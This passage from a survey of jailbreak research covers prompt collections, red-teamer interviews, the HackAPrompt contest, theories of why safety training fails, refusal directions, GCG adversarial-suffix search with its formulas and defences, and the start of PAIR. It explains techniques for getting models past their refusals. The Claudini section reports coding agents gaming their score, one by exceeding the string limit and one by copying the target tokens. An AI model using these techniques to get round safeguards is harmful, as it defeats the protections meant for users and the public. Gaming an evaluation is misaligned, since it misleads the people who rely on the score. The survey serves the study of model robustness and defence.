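| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The rates for plain questions are high because the list included political lobbying and legal and financial advice, and the models often answered those questions without any jailbreak. On illegal activity, GPT-3.5 answered 5 per cent of the plain questions, 52 per cent with the average jailbreak prompt and all of them with the best one. On lobbying, the average jailbreak prompt reduced its rate from 97 to 90 per cent, partly because some personas declined to write campaign emails, saying this was outside their role. Dolly, an open model trained without reinforcement learning from human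 feedback, answered nearly everything even without a jailbreak.

Most people had written these prompts for ChatGPT, but the best ones also worked on other companies' models. Five prompts succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

The average prompt succeeded 69 per cent of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67 per cent on the June version, but only 10 per cent on the November version. The success rate for plain questions hardly changed. The November version even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum was inside one of these prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak rather than the question. Slightly altering the prompts raised the best success rate from 48 to 86 per cent.

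### The people who wrote them

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just as attacking language models was becoming a hobby. They started with the people who posted most about it and asked each of them to suggest others. The interviewees included researchers, engineers at large technology companies, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

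The interviewees did not agree on a name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming, four prompt injection and only two jailbreaking. Others preferred alchemy or spellcasting. One said it was not engineering and compared it to "hacking at something with a machete". Their most common metaphor for a model was a fortress with walls to get around.

Inie and colleagues found that the people they interviewed were motivated mainly by curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm that the models might do. The interviewees worked by hand and looked for a model's limits without malicious intent. They built on one another's prompts and were careful to give credit. From the interviews, the researchers listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

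The researchers chose the name "red teaming", but they apply it to anyone who attacks models and shares the results to benefit developers and the public, with or without a company's permission. Their finding about intent comes from interviews with people who published openly, and they acknowledge that a criminal would have been unlikely to admit to being one. They approached 12 people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

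*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 people with varied backgrounds as they wrote jailbreaks. According to Inie and colleagues' summary, even participants without training in computing or language models succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to do better.

A public contest in 2023 attracted far more people. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 participants wrote over 600,000 prompts, competing for $37,500 in prizes. Each of the ten challenges gave a model a job, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and inserted the contestant's text into the instructions. Contestants usually had to make the model output only "I have been PWNED", but in some challenges they had to extract a hidden key. They could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or Google's open model Flan-T5.

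Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days, although the organisers had thought their instructions were robust. Nobody ever solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. On the practice page, 7.7 per cent of 560,161 prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2 per cent of the 41,596 that contestants submitted for scoring. The same people were attacking the same models in both cases, so a success rate can depend heavily on whether the researcher counts the failed drafts.

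Scoring also shaped the attacks. For a prompt of |p| tokens against a challenge of difficulty d, the score was

$$s = d \times (100{,}000 - |p|)$$

and the organisers doubled it if the target was ChatGPT. ChatGPT tended to add unwanted words after the winning phrase, so one team padded its prompt with thousands of tokens until the model had room for only a very short reply. A few thousand tokens cost a few per cent of the score, while a success on ChatGPT doubled it. The trick raised scores on the leaderboard, but it would be useless to someone who wants a long answer. Inie and colleagues question more generally whether such an artificial goal influenced the contestants' strategies.

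The contest was mostly prompt injection in Willison's sense, since no safety training forbids the winning phrase. It is still good evidence that written instructions alone are a poor defence. Schulhoff and colleagues catalogued 29 techniques and compared the problem to social engineering, in which a fraudster talks a person into breaking the rules. They suspect that the problem may be as impossible to eliminate as social engineering. The comparison has limits, since politeness did not seem to help and "please" was significantly less common in successful prompts.

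### Two ways that safety training fails

These collections show that certain prompts worked, but they don't explain why a model that refuses a question would answer it for a retired quizmaster. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, both arising from how developers train models.

Wei and colleagues call one reason that jailbreaks work "competing objectives". A chatbot learns to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other two. Suppose the player tells the guessing-game bot to begin its reply with a cheerful promise to reveal the answer. Training discourages the bot from refusing harmless instructions like this one, so it writes the promise. A refusal hardly ever follows such a sentence in the training text, so the most likely continuation is the answer. They call this technique prefix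 injection. Refusal suppression works similarly. The prompt includes a harmless-looking rule about wording, and following it makes the model less likely to use the words that usually begin a refusal. Once the model has started to answer, it tends to finish.

The other cause, mismatched generalisation, occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. A model learns to predict text from an enormous variety of writing, but safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 could follow a request written in Base64, a standard code that turns data into strings of letters and digits, but its safety training had probably included few or no refusals of such requests. Ciphers, rare languages and unusual output formats can exploit the same gap.

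A single prompt can exploit two weaknesses at once. DAN's long list of rules relied on the model's tendency to follow instructions, and the DAN character may also have been unlike anything in the model's safety training.

### The experiments

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including some controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They tried the methods on 32 requests from the companies' own red teaming, then the three best on 317 more, which they had not looked at while designing the attacks. They labelled the answers by hand.

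For several methods, the researchers changed only the element that was supposed to make the attack work. Prefix injection succeeded with GPT-4 on 22 per cent of the 32 requests, but on 6 per cent when the required opening was only "Hello!". Refusal suppression succeeded on 25 per cent, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules to encourage apologies. Both results fit the theory of competing objectives, though with so few requests the difference between 22 and 6 per cent is only five answers.

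Combining techniques worked much better. The best combination, which used techniques based on both causes, succeeded on 94 per cent of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81 per cent with Claude. On the larger set, it succeeded on 93 and 87 per cent. At least one method worked on each model for every one of the 32 requests. On the larger set, at least one of the three best methods worked for 96 per cent of requests with GPT-4 and 99 per cent with Claude. The requests in the smaller set almost never succeeded when submitted unchanged.

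Claude refused every role-play attack, including one from Jailbreak Chat that worked on GPT-4 75 per cent of the time. But it also refused a harmless request inside the same role play. The November version of GPT-3.5 later behaved similarly, refusing to add 1 and 1. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to reject this type of prompt, but other types of attack still worked.

These models are now old, and contests and government tests have since measured how well publicly known techniques work on the models of 2026. Wei and colleagues also left attacks over several turns as an open question. Researchers later developed such attacks, including Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

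### Why larger models would not solve it

Developers could hope that bigger models, trained on more data, would simply understand what they should refuse. Wei and colleagues argue that neither cause would disappear. For competing objectives, they point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. In outline, its training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[\log \pi]$$

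Here π is the model in training, and r(x, y) is the reward for giving response y to prompt x, which includes the reward for refusing forbidden requests. The KL term measures how far π has moved from the earlier model π₀, and the last term rewards π for predicting ordinary text well. β and γ set the weights of these two terms. The formula therefore trades safety against staying close to a text predictor, and using it to train a larger model would involve the same trade-off. The paper suggests that developers may have to include human values from the first stage of training.

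Mismatched generalisation could get worse as models grew, because every new ability needs its own safety measures. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear reply to 91 per cent of the requests in Base64, mostly because it couldn't read them. GPT-4, the larger model, was vulnerable because it could read them, and it answered 34 per cent.

The evidence on size is mixed, however. In the same experiments, role play was much less effective on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Liu and colleagues also found GPT-4 harder to attack. Shen and colleagues found no difference in the average success rate. GPT-4 also had more safety training, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. They do support the narrower claim that a more capable model can resist old attacks and still be open to new ones.

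Wei and colleagues conclude that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A classifier that can't decode Base64, for example, won't detect a forbidden request written in it.

Their explanation became the standard one, but they could confirm it only indirectly on closed models. It can also be made to fit most successful attacks after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood, and tried to refine the two causes by looking at the kinds of language each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) used combined attacks to test mismatched generalisation. Its hypothesis was that techniques a model resists separately can succeed together.

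### Refusal inside the model

Researchers can look inside open models for the mechanism behind jailbreaks. When a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. This list can be treated as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space sometimes corresponds to a recognisable concept.

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusal. The method is to average the activations for prompts that a model refuses, average those for prompts that it answers, and subtract:

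$$\mathbf{r} = \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{refused}}) - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{answered}})$$

They then intervened. If r̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1, the part of an activation h that lies along it can be removed everywhere in the model:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Chat models that had refused nearly all the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench refused far fewer after this change. Adding **r** instead made them refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded that this one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

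This changes the model's internal workings rather than the prompt, so it isn't a jailbreak in the narrower sense. But it helps explain why prompts could succeed so often. Refusal depended heavily on one signal, and a prompt that keeps that signal weak could have a similar effect.

Later work confirmed the basic result but found more than one such direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and used it to study why models refuse less when they must answer with a letter, as in a multiple-choice test. That effect is close to refusal suppression, since the format leaves no room to decline. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that affect refusal almost independently of one another. Each further direction was less effective than the last,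 perhaps because a model has only a few or because the search gets harder.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the kinds of refusal, with other features shaping the style of each. Arditi and colleagues' single direction was therefore useful for controlling refusal but did not fully describe it.

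If a jailbreak works through competing objectives, the model should still represent the request as harmful, whereas it might not if the request falls outside its safety training. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal in 2025. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. That fits competing objectives for those jailbreaks, but it doesn't rule out the other cause for, say, a request in an obscure cipher.

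### The first few tokens

Prefix injection depends on how a reply begins, and Qi and colleagues traced this to a specific weakness in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model assigns a probability to a response y one token at a time:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\; P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

Safety training can make a harmful response unlikely by lowering only the first few of these probabilities, because a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. Qi and colleagues found that safety training had worked mainly this way in the Gemma and Llama 2 models. If the model gets past the opening without refusing, the later probabilities are close to those of a model without safety training. Wei and colleagues had earlier inferred this behaviour in GPT-4 without access to the model's internals. Qi and colleagues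 also showed that developers could make safety training harder to undo by limiting changes to the probabilities of the early tokens during further training. They noted that the number of tokens safety training affects may be only one kind of depth.

The weakness comes from the training method, and its severity varies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of training with direct preference optimisation, a common method that makes a preferred response more likely and a rejected one less so. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the token at each position in 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with direct preference optimisation and 9.0 with staged training. Direct preference optimisation therefore had some effect on these later tokens, but not always enough. The staged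 models also held up better when an attacker supplied the start of the answer.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations still carry signs of harm partway through a harmful response, and that these signs grow clearer as the response goes on. They showed when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, where safety training has taught the model to decide whether to refuse, but hardly showed at the words the model was writing.

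## Adversarial strings found by search, from July 2023

In prefix injection, an attacker asks a model to begin its reply agreeably, which often gets it past the first few tokens, where safety training has the most effect. In July 2023, researchers showed that a program could produce the same kind of opening without anyone writing an instruction. The program searched for a string of tokens to add to the request, so finding each new string took computing time rather than human ingenuity. The method developed from attacks on much simpler language software.

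### Using gradients on text

An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can use the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. An attacker can't change text this way, because no token lies partway between "cat" and "dog".

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way around the problem. Their target was a program that sorted news stories into four topics and read them one character at a time. To such a program, each character is a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and the others are 0. Real text contains only ones and zeros, but the program's formulas also accept values in between, so an attacker can calculate how its error J would change if one entry fell slightly and another rose. The estimated effect of replacing character a with character b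 is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible replacement in the story. Testing the replacements one at a time would require running the program thousands of times.

In one example, a program labelled a story about the centenary of Soweto, which ended "in a mood of optimism", as world news with 57 per cent confidence. After the attack changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, the program labelled the story science and technology with 95 per cent confidence. When the attack could change up to a tenth of the characters, the program confidently mislabelled more than 90 per cent of stories. Human readers' median accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the altered stories.

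*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two later methods that replaced tokens rather than single characters. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues published universal adversarial triggers, which are short sequences that cause the same failure when added to many different inputs. Some that they found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. In 2020, Shin and colleagues addressed a weakness in HotFlip, which estimates the effect of a tiny change even though replacing a token is a large one. Their method, AutoPrompt, chooses a position in the text, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, and then runs the model on each to see which helps most.

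### Were the models robust or the attacks weak?

Chatbots at first seemed to resist these methods. In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two of the best available, ARCA and GBDA. Each could choose 30 tokens to make a model produce a particular toxic word or phrase. With those tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84 per cent of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but only 8 per cent of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot that had some. GBDA succeeded 16 per cent of the time on GPT-2 and 1 per cent on Vicuna. The chat format made the task harder because the software adds a marker for the assistant's turn after the user's text, so the attacker never controls the last tokens before the reply.

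These failures could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were poor. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests they knew were solvable. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but it may write a closing bracket if the preceding text opened one. They tried up to a million short sequences in front of a phrase, picked a very rare continuation that one of them caused, and tested whether each attack could find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of the tests and GBDA 3.1 per cent. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6 and 9.5 per cent.

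The attacks were therefore too weak to show whether a model was safe. The researchers also attacked open chatbots that accept images, where an attacker can adjust pixel values almost continuously, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better search over text would work too. Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote the paper that confirmed this a month later.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues called their method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an adversarial string, usually 20 tokens long, to the end.

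A judge's verdict is a poor guide for such a search. Nearly every string fails at first, and a verdict of False doesn't reveal which failure came closest. GCG therefore uses a substitute that varies smoothly, namely the probability that the reply will begin with a chosen opening. If x is the request followed by the string, and y* is an opening of H tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\left(y^{*}_i \mid x,\, y^{*}_1, \ldots, y^{*}_{i-1}\right)$$

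The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin with y*, and it grows as that opening becomes less likely.

The opening agrees to the request and restates it, for example "Sure, here is" followed by what the user asked for. If the target were only the word "Sure", the search might find a string that makes the model agree to something else, such as telling a joke. A complete forbidden answer would also be a poor target, because it would rule out every other acceptable answer and tie the string to one request.

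*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, notes that one Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. There are about two million ways to replace a single token in one of these strings.

GCG narrows the possible token replacements in two stages. It first uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist, for each position, the k tokens estimated to reduce the loss most. It then draws a random sample of replacements from these shortlists, runs the model on each resulting string and measures the actual loss. It keeps the replacement with the lowest loss and repeats the process from the new string. The search is called "greedy" because it takes the best replacement found at each step, and "coordinate" refers to a position in the string.

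The main difference between AutoPrompt and GCG is that AutoPrompt chooses one position in the string before comparing replacements, whereas GCG compares replacements across the whole string. When the researchers tried to make Vicuna output an exact forbidden sentence, GCG succeeded for 88 per cent of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 25 per cent, with the same number of trial runs per step.

### The search on a four-word vocabulary

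Suppose the string in the guessing game has two positions, each of which can hold "lamp", "river", "spoon" or "tidy". The player asks the bot for the secret word and wants a reply that begins with "Gladly". The search starts with "lamp lamp", which gives "Gladly" a probability of 0.02, so the loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.91.

Based on the gradient, two of the six possible replacements would probably give a worse result, so the search shortlists the other four, two for each position. It tests three of these, chosen at random. The numbers in this example are invented.

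| Replacement | Change in loss estimated from gradient | Measured probability of "Gladly" | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word to "river" | −1.2 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| First word to "tidy" | −0.3 | not drawn | not drawn |
| Second word to "spoon" | −0.9 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Second word to "tidy" | −0.7 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

"River" ranked highest by gradient, but in the test "spoon" does much better, and "tidy" in second place makes the result worse. The string becomes "lamp spoon". In the next round, changing the first word to "river" raises the probability of "Gladly" to 0.60 and lowers the loss to 0.51, making "Gladly" the most likely opening. If AutoPrompt had picked the first position at the start, it would have missed "spoon" in that round.

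To make a string universal, the search adds up the losses for m different requests:

$$\min_{s} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j(q_j \oplus s)$$

Here s is the string, q_j is the jth request and ⊕ means joining the two. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the string worked on all the earlier ones. Adding up losses from several models also made the string more likely to transfer to other models.

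### Results and reaction

The researchers took their requests from AdvBench, a test set they wrote. They optimised one string on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98 per cent of the new requests with Vicuna and 84 per cent with Llama 2, Meta's open chat model. AutoPrompt also succeeded on 98 per cent with Vicuna, but on only 35 per cent with Llama 2.

The transfer tests measured how often strings optimised on two open chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco, worked on the closed models of the time. The table gives the share of 388 new requests that succeeded with these strings added.

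| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a written instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With one string from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| With several strings, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row favours the attacker, who could try three strings and a fourth made by joining them. PaLM 2 also wrote eight replies to each prompt, and only one had to count as a success. Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat higher figures, 87.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent for GPT-4. Where the strings failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request and got nearly all of them to work.

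The strings contained some readable text. Part of one read like a clumsy instruction to restate the request with an agreeable opening, although the search had started from an arbitrary string and the loss did not reward readability.

The parts of GCG already existed in similar forms, as its inventors acknowledged, but their combination created a new problem for safety training, which had mostly prepared models for prompts written by hand. Anyone with an open model could now produce new strings automatically, and the researchers released their code. They warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working, but a search can find new strings after old ones are blocked. Image recognition offered a discouraging precedent. After a decade of research, Zou and colleagues wrote, developers almost never used the best defences against adversarial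 images, because these were slow, made the models less accurate and stopped only narrow kinds of attack.

### Filters and traps

Odd-looking strings suggested an obvious defence. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. For a text of n tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Random tokens score much higher than ordinary sentences, so the filter blocks any input above a threshold. A lower threshold would catch more adversarial strings but could also block computer code, tables or text in a language the filter's model predicts poorly.

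Attackers can respond by searching for readable text instead. AutoDAN, for example, starts with jailbreaks written by people, then combines and mutates them over many generations, keeping those that work best. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports that the resulting prompts are coherent enough to evade simple detection rules. A perplexity filter is also useless against persona prompts such as DAN, which are written in ordinary English. Zou and colleagues expected detectors in general to fail, since attackers had beaten all those proposed for images. Perplexity filtering is therefore a reasonable defence against the raw output of GCG, but not against search in general.

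Another option is to train the model on the attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues had tried this with their news classifier, and it reduced the attack's success rate from 98 to 69 per cent, which they still considered unacceptable. They generated the training attacks with a faster but weaker search than the one they used for testing.

Du and colleagues train the model to mislead the search. They choose trap tokens and adjust a small set of extra weights so that a string containing one has a lower loss than similar strings without one. A search that follows the loss moves towards these strings, but the training also keeps their loss too high for them to work reliably as jailbreaks. If one does work, the trap token shows that it came from a search on that model. The researchers report an average attack success rate below 0.01 per cent on open models and say they could trace an average of 87.9 per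 cent of strings. They also report that the defence still worked when attackers knew the trap tokens. These are the designers' own tests, and many earlier defences with attack success rates near zero failed once other researchers adapted their attacks.

### Agreeable openings and useless answers

GCG's loss depends only on the first words of the reply. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, describe replies that begin with "Sure" and then wander off into irrelevant text. They call this target string overfitting, because a long search can make the opening very likely without making the rest any better. Let A be the event that the reply opens agreeably and B the event that it opens with a refusal. Then

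$$P(\text{success}) = P(A)\,P(\text{success} \mid A) + P(B)\,P(\text{success} \mid B)$$

The last term is small because a reply that starts by refusing rarely goes on to help. GCG raises P(A), but P(success | A) can stay low. Wang and colleagues report that many methods of this type succeed less than half the time on Llama 2 models.

Some early tests could misjudge whether an attack had succeeded. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This rule can count an agreeable opening followed by nonsense as a success, and it counts a full answer as a failure if it contains the word "illegal", which is on the list.

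Wang and colleagues try to improve both parts of the first term. Their method searches for a string, lets the target respond, and gives any failed responses to an attacker model. The attacker model describes what went wrong and adds an instruction against it to the readable part of the prompt. Then the search resumes. An agreeable opening can help a jailbreak but is not enough for one. In the guessing game, if the bot said "Gladly!" and then talked only about toast, the new instruction would tell it not to change the subject.

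### Searching without gradients

GCG requires the model's weights, but random search, a cruder method, does not. It changes some tokens in the string at random and keeps the change only if the desired opening becomes more likely. This requires only the log-probabilities of possible first tokens, which some companies have supplied to customers. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens.

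Maksym Andriushchenko and two colleagues combined random search with a hand-written template that told the model how to lay out its answer. The template made a useful answer more likely once the answer's opening was right. Wang and colleagues criticized the template because someone had to adapt it to each model and its rigid layout suited some requests badly. Numbered steps, for instance, are an awkward format for an email. In this form, the method also stops working if a company withholds the log-probabilities.

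### Learning to generate strings

Each GCG search starts from scratch, and finding a single string can take minutes. HotFlip, an earlier method, also carried nothing over from one example to the next, so *White-to-Black* (2019) trained another model to imitate HotFlip's output. AmpleGCG (2024) applied this idea to jailbreaks by using successful strings to train a generator that takes a request and proposes strings for it.

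SALSA removes the request from the process. Rajput and Subramanyam suppose that strings which work on many requests have something in common that a model can learn. They took 1,686 strings that other researchers had found with GCG on small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and used them to train a variational autoencoder. This type of model learns to compress each string s into a short list of numbers z and to rebuild the string from that list. Training also keeps the lists close to a standard bell-curve distribution. To get a new string s, the program draws a random list z and decodes it:

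$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad s \sim p_\theta(s \mid z)$$

SALSA's generator is very small by current standards. It produced strings for one request in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus, an improved AmpleGCG, and 367 seconds for GCG. On Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, SALSA succeeded on 96 per cent of 100 requests and AmpleGCG-Plus on 99 per cent.

Both figures count a request as fulfilled if any of 100 strings works. With only one string per request, SALSA succeeded 5 per cent of the time. If every string had an independent 5 per cent chance, the expected success rate after N attempts would be

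$$1 - 0.95^{N}$$

which is 54 per cent for 15 attempts and 72 per cent for 25. The measured rates were 48 and 73 per cent. SALSA's strength on this model therefore comes mostly from producing many weak strings cheaply, and a company that noticed a customer sending dozens of strange failures could interrupt the attack.

Methods with equal success rates also differed in the quality of the answers they produced. Four researchers rated 40 responses from Mistral 7B that an automatic judge, which returns only True or False, had marked as successful. On a scale from 1 to 5 for relevance to the request, responses obtained with SALSA averaged 4.62 and those obtained with AmpleGCG-Plus averaged 3.62.

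### Coding agents design new searches

*Claudini* (2026) extends this automation by having language models write the search program instead of the prompts or strings. Researchers at MATS, Imperial College London and institutes in Tübingen gave coding agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published methods and their scores. An agent read the results, wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computing and repeated the cycle, typically for about 100 rounds.

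In the main experiment, the methods had to make a model output ten random tokens. The researchers chose this harmless task because random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so success depends on how well a method searches. On new targets, Claude's best method reached an average loss of 0.26. The researchers also tuned the settings of 25 existing methods with standard software, and the best of these reached 2.45. Kimi K2.6, an open model, independently produced a method based on the same basic idea, which reached 0.24.

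The new methods also worked on tasks the agents had not designed them for. One was a prompt injection test on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The attacker had to make the model print "Hacked" instead of following the user's harmless instruction. Claude's best method succeeded on all 50 examples, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier method after tuning. In a separate experiment on an open safeguard model, the agents' best method succeeded on 80 per cent of requests, compared with 48 per cent for the best existing one.

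The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted settings. Their few original ideas were ways to escape when a search got stuck. When Claude started with only GCG, its best loss during development was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The agents also cheated. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it began lengthening the string beyond the limit and searching for lucky random starting points, which improved its score during development but not on new requests. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could copy the ten target tokens into the string.

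*Claudini* argues that defences should at least survive attacks designed this way. The case is strong, since recombining known ideas was enough to beat every published method in these tests, and people who propose defences can run the same procedure with modest effort. The results are weaker evidence that agents will discover new kinds of attack. All the resulting methods also need the target's gradients.

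### Transfer and current models

Transfer is the most disputed part of the original result. Zou and colleagues suggested that the high success rates on GPT-3.5 might be misleading, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses. A string that works on a partial copy is more likely to work on the original. This would also help to explain the 2 per cent success rate on Claude 2, although Claude's chat website seemed to have an input filter as well. Longer searches did not always improve transfer. In one run, success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then fell as the string became too specialised.

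Later tests found much weaker transfer in some cases. Rajput and Subramanyam trained AmpleGCG-Plus on strings from Llama 2. It succeeded on 98 per cent of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 per cent with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, even with 100 attempts per request. Adding strings from Vicuna and Guanaco raised the GPT-4o figure to 22 per cent, and SALSA reached 45 per cent. The source of the strings seems to matter more than the generator. Strings taken directly from SALSA's training collection, without a generator, succeeded on 32 per cent of requests. The tests used 100 requests, so the margins of error around 32 and 45 per cent overlap.

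Individual strings also vary greatly in how many requests they work on. According to Rajput and Subramanyam's summary, Ben-Tov and colleagues found in 2025 that the most universal strings strongly influence how the model processes the last tokens before its reply, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. This fits the finding that safety training often acts on the opening tokens of a reply, and it helps explain why some strings work on requests that were not used in the search.

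Open models remain vulnerable. SALSA, again with 100 attempts per request, succeeded on all 100 requests with each of three newer ones: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral Small 24B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Wang and colleagues report that their combination of string and template worked on 24 models, including some from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

There is much less evidence on the strongest closed models. Neither *SALSA* nor *Claudini* tests a closed frontier model released in 2026, and *Claudini* used such models only to design attacks. The 2023 transfer rates provide almost no evidence about these models, and the low rates on GPT-4o are weak evidence that they are safe. Outsiders can't run GCG or its white-box successors on a closed model, but the company that holds the weights can.

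## Language models that write jailbreaks, from October 2023

GCG needs the target model's weights, and writing prompts by hand is slow. In October 2023, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania automated the writing by having one language model write a prompt and revise it based on the target's refusal, much as users had kept updating DAN. Perez and colleagues had already used an attacker model in 2022, but it generated questions in bulk without aiming for a particular result.

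### How PAIR revises a goal

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, named their method Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. Chao and Robey also worked on JailbreakBench. PAIR needs only black-box access and repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt intended to make the target model fulfil it.
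2. The target model responds.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the response and returns a score.
4. If the attempt failed, the software adds the prompt, response and score to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model writes a new prompt.

Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of the attacker model's instructions. One recommends role play, another logical argument and the third an appeal to authority. Each includes sample prompts and reasons why they might work. The attacker model must also explain how each new prompt improves on the earlier ones, because models often do better when they reason in writing.

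The attacker model receives the whole history of attempts, but each prompt to the target model starts a new conversation. Earlier refusals therefore can't influence the target's reply, and a successful jailbreak is a single prompt that anyone can reuse.

A single line of attempts can get stuck on a bad idea, so PAIR runs several separate streams. Chao and colleagues usually ran 30 streams of up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries to the target per attack.

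### Three rounds against the secret-word bot

Suppose the goal is to make the guessing-game bot state its secret word, "marmalade", which the attacker model doesn't know. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 10, where 10 means the reply contains the word. The rounds and scores here are invented.

| Round | Attacker model's prompt | Bot's reply | Score | What to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims to be a proofreader who must check the spelling of the answer | Declines and offers a hint about breakfast | 1 | The prompt mentions the answer, which makes the request easy to recognise. Ask for something in which the word would come up anyway. |
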